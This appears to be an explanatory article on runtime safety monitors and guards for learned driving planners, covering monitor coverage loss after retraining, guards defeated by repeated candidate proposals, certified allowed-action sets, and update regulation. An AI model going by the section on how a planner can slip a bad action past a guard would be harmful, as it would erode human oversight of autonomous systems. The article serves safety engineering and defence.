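Terrosi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network, the controller, to turn sensor data directly into driving commands in the CARLA simulator. A conventional program, the monitor, read a lidar that the controller did not use. It tracked objects over two successive scans and braked hard if the car was about to hit one. They saved the controller at five points in its training, as versions 1 to 5, and kept the monitor the same throughout.

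Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 routes at four traffic levels with four random variations of each. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same run with the monitor connected, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. They defined the monitor's coverage as

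coverage = crashes the monitor prevented / crashes that would happen without it

The table compares versions 2 and 5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
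| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, version 5 was the safest of the five versions without the monitor, but version 2 was the safest with it. When there were twice as many vehicles, version 5 alone would have crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often.

A company that measured coverage with version 2 and assumed it still applied to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

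These results do not show how common the problem is. Without the monitor, the controllers would have crashed every one to three kilometres, which let the researchers count many crashes quickly. The increase in default traffic is only 4% and could be chance. The monitor still made every version safer, and the car with version 5 crashed less than the car with version 1. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect exists, so a safety argument cannot assume it is absent. Their test may also have overstated the monitor's benefit, because the monitor could never cause a crash in it, whereas hard braking on a real road can lead to a collision from behind.

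### Why coverage fell

The argument that the experiment undermines is a simple multiplication:

crash rate = rate of hazards the controller creates × (1 − coverage)

Splitting the crash rate into two factors lets engineers estimate each one separately, with much less testing than measuring the crash rate directly would need. But coverage is an average over the hazards that a particular controller creates, so a new controller changes both factors.

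This happened because training removed hazards that the monitor was already handling. In the table, crashes in default traffic that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre between versions 2 and 5, while those it could not prevent stayed at about 0.12. A stopped car straight ahead, for instance, may be easy for both a controller and a lidar program to handle, much as two diverse channels handle the same easy scenes and miss the same hard ones.

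A fall in coverage is harmless if the number of unprevented crashes stays the same. The car becomes less safe when training also adds hazards that the monitor cannot handle, as it apparently did with more vehicles. For example, a planner that learns to keep up with traffic could follow other cars so closely that emergency braking comes too late.

Terrosi and colleagues suggest studying whether coverage would fall further if developers used the monitor's alerts in training. That seems likely, because the training would then target the hazards the monitor detects. Developers who want a safer planner have good reason to use those alerts, but they could no longer rely on the coverage they had measured earlier.

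### Ten proposals instead of one

A new planner can also weaken a guard by offering it more choices. Many generative planners produce a batch of candidate paths, or try again after a rejection. Suppose the guard tests each path statistically, for instance with a learned model that scores its safety, and wrongly passes one bad path in 20. If every candidate is bad and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates passes is

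1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

where α is the chance of passing a single bad candidate.

| Bad proposals | Chance that at least one passes, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

The planner can defeat the guard without being adversarial if it keeps submitting paths until one passes, which is how engineers normally operate such planners. A company that increased the number of candidate paths from one to ten would make this failure eight times as likely without changing the guard's code.

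The size of the effect depends on how the guard's errors are related. If the guard makes the same mistake on every candidate, ten attempts are no more dangerous than one. If its errors never coincide, the chance of passing at least one bad candidate can reach *k*α, or 50% for ten candidates at a 5% error rate. Engineers can allow for this worst case by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of attempts, so that a guard facing ten candidates passes each bad one at most 0.5% of the time. They then have to limit the number of attempts, and raising that limit requires a stricter test.

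Bansal and colleagues designed a guard that gives the planner the reason for rejecting a proposal and then checks another. The safety argument survives these repeated proposals only because the design requires that the guard's check never pass an unsafe action.

### Certifying the whole set of allowed actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the guard work out the full set of actions it will allow before it considers a proposal. The guard is then in error if this set contains any unsafe action. Under their first theorem, the highest chance of executing an unsafe proposal in any control cycle, over all possible planners, equals the chance that the guard is in error.

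The car executes a proposal only if it is in the allowed set, so it can execute an unsafe action only if the set contains one. If the set does contain one, some planner could choose it. The number of proposals therefore has no effect on the limit.

Suppose the guard's radar places a man between 18 and 22 metres ahead of the car. With the earlier braking figures and the 2-metre gap, the highest safe speed is 10.8 metres per second if he is at 18 metres and 12.3 if he is at 22. The guard limits the car to 10.8, whether the planner proposes fifty speeds or a thousand. The guard makes a dangerous error only if the man is closer than 18 metres. If the radar's range is wrong in this way once in 20 measurements, the risk of a dangerous error in that cycle is at most 5%, however many proposals the planner makes.

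Over a journey of *T* control cycles, the limit becomes

P(any safety violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α₁ to α_T are the limits on the chance of a faulty set in each cycle, and η is the chance that the proof behind the guard and fallback does not hold in operation. If the guard derives its set from the estimated state by fixed calculations, with no statistical test of its own, this simplifies to

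P(any safety violation) ≤ Γ + η

where Γ is the chance that the true state is outside the guard's estimated range at any time in the journey.

Neither formula contains the planner, so the limit still holds if the manufacturer retrains it or even replaces it during the journey. It depends on these assumptions:

- The planner can reach the actuators only through the guard, and the guard does not rely on unchecked information from it. A rule that skipped the check whenever the planner reported high confidence would break this condition.
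- The design-time proof is valid, including the claim that the fallback keeps the car safe from every state in which the guard might start it.
- The errors in the estimated state have a known limit that holds whichever planner is driving. If engineers measured the radar's errors only on trips with the old planner, the evidence may not carry over to a new one that takes the car closer to metal barriers.
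- A single guard controls the actuators. With separate guards for steering and braking, engineers would have to work out the limits again.

The condition on state estimation is very demanding. At ten checks a second, a target of 10⁻⁷ violations per hour allows a violation probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹² per check. The version with Γ avoids dividing the target among checks, but engineers still need evidence that the estimate stays correct for the whole hour with the same high probability. Combining ordinary 95% ranges does not provide that evidence. If a guard estimates 13 quantities with independent errors and a 95% range for each, all 13 ranges are correct only about 51% of the time.

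Wan and colleagues remove the planner from the calculation, but the manufacturer still has a hard statistical problem with the guard's sensors. That problem is more manageable than assuring a planner because the sensors may stay the same for years while the planner changes every month.

### Why both results can be right

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, whereas Wan and colleagues conclude that a change to the planner requires no new safety argument. Their conclusions differ because they consider different kinds of claim.

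Suppose engineers have proved that a guarded car has at most one collision in a million hours, whichever planner it uses. Over that period, the old planner would cause 100 collisions without the guard and one with it, so the guard's coverage (the share of collisions it prevents) is 99%. A new planner would cause two without the guard and one with it, so coverage is 50%. Coverage has nearly halved, but the car is as safe as before and still within the limit.

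A manufacturer that relied on the 99% figure has to measure it again for the new planner, whereas the proved limit still applies if its assumptions hold. Nobody had proved such a limit for the monitor in the CARLA experiment. The monitor failed to prevent about a quarter of version 2's crashes, and nothing restricted how many more a later version might cause.

The safety argument would still hold if another planner raised the collision rate from 0.2 to 1 per million hours, a fivefold increase, because it relies on a limit, which doesn't predict the actual rate. The manufacturer therefore has to be willing to accept a car that performs as badly as the limit allows, even if its current planner does much better.

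Some guards appear to have a proved safe set but are not separate from the planner. A barrier certificate is a function that marks out a region the machine will not leave, and engineers can train a neural network to serve as one. The certificate may then be valid only for the controller it was trained with. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes retraining the barrier and controller together. A manufacturer with such a guard has to renew its evidence for every new controller, much as it would with measured coverage.

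### Changes to the machine

Even a correct proof depends on facts about the machine. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested what happens when those facts change. They trained a controller to steer a simple simulated vehicle around ten circular obstacles to a goal. A guard, which they call a shield, altered any command that would bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle. It required the distance to each obstacle to be at least the braking distance

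m v² / 2F

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force.

The researchers then varied the braking force from 0.25 to 1.75 times its original value, and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 times. They ran five controllers for 100 episodes at each setting. When the shield kept its old values, collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. When the researchers gave the shield the new values, there were no collisions. Retraining the controller made little further difference in most settings. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often because the vehicle needed more room to stop.

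This was a very simple vehicle with no sensor noise, but the car has the same dependence. Worn brakes or a heavy load would make the guard's 16-metre limit too short, as a slippery road does. The manufacturer can replace the whole planner without changing the proof, but switching tyre or brake suppliers may invalidate it.

### What a change record should contain

A manufacturer whose claim rests on measured coverage has to repeat the measurement with the whole car after every change in this table. It needs less evidence after a change if the claim rests on a proved safe set.

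| Change | New evidence for a proved safe set |
|---|---|
| Retrained planner of the same size | The guard, fallback and sensors are the same versions; the rate of fallback stops is still tolerable |
| Larger planner | As above, plus repeated memory and timing tests |
| More proposals per cycle | Timing tests; nothing further if the guard fixes its allowed set first |
| Weaker brakes, different tyres or a heavier load | Updated limits and a check that the proof still holds |
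| New radar or a new radar position | New measurements of its errors |

The record should include the rate of fallback stops, even though Wan and colleagues treat it as a performance measure. They assume the fallback is safe, but a stop on a motorway carries its own risk, and the total risk grows with every extra stop the planner causes.

For each change, the record should also contain the request, the impact analysis, the names of those who authorised it, the software versions and the test results. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict the effects of a machine's actions, adds a log from operation that includes the time, model version, sensor configuration, action, reason for any intervention, and result. The manufacturer can use this log to compare how often the guard intervenes under each planner version.

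The survey recommends testing each proposed update on a frozen set of scenarios, releasing it gradually, and keeping an earlier version available. If warning signs increase, the company should stop further learning, restore the earlier version, narrow the conditions of use or bring in human reviewers. Tests on the frozen scenarios should run the planner and the guard together, because separate tests of version 5 and the monitor in CARLA would have shown only that version 5 drove better and that the monitor had not changed.

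*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, but a change to the machine's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. It also warns against releasing an update just because its average benchmark score has improved.

### Recent rules on updating AI in approved products

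The most practical approach comes from medicine. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device ask the US regulator to approve future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop, validate and release them, and their likely impact. If the regulator accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission for each planned change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

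A similar plan would suit the car. It could allow the manufacturer to retrain a planner of fixed size, and it could set the tests each version must pass and exclude changes to the guard. However, the FDA's guidance does not cover cars, and ISO/PAS 8800 is stricter about AI that has a safety requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the standard requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation. A planner with no safety requirement falls outside that rule, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep the safety claim on the guard.

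European rules are less settled. The EU's AI Act has provisions on "substantial modification" of high-risk systems, but in June 2026 CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on what the term means in practice. It also reported that the high-risk rules would apply from late 2027 or 2028.

For cars, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation relies on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer whose safety case cites the planner's test results will therefore have more to revise after retraining than one whose case rests on a proved guard. The regulation is not yet in force. The UN notified governments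 of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it will be formally adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months.
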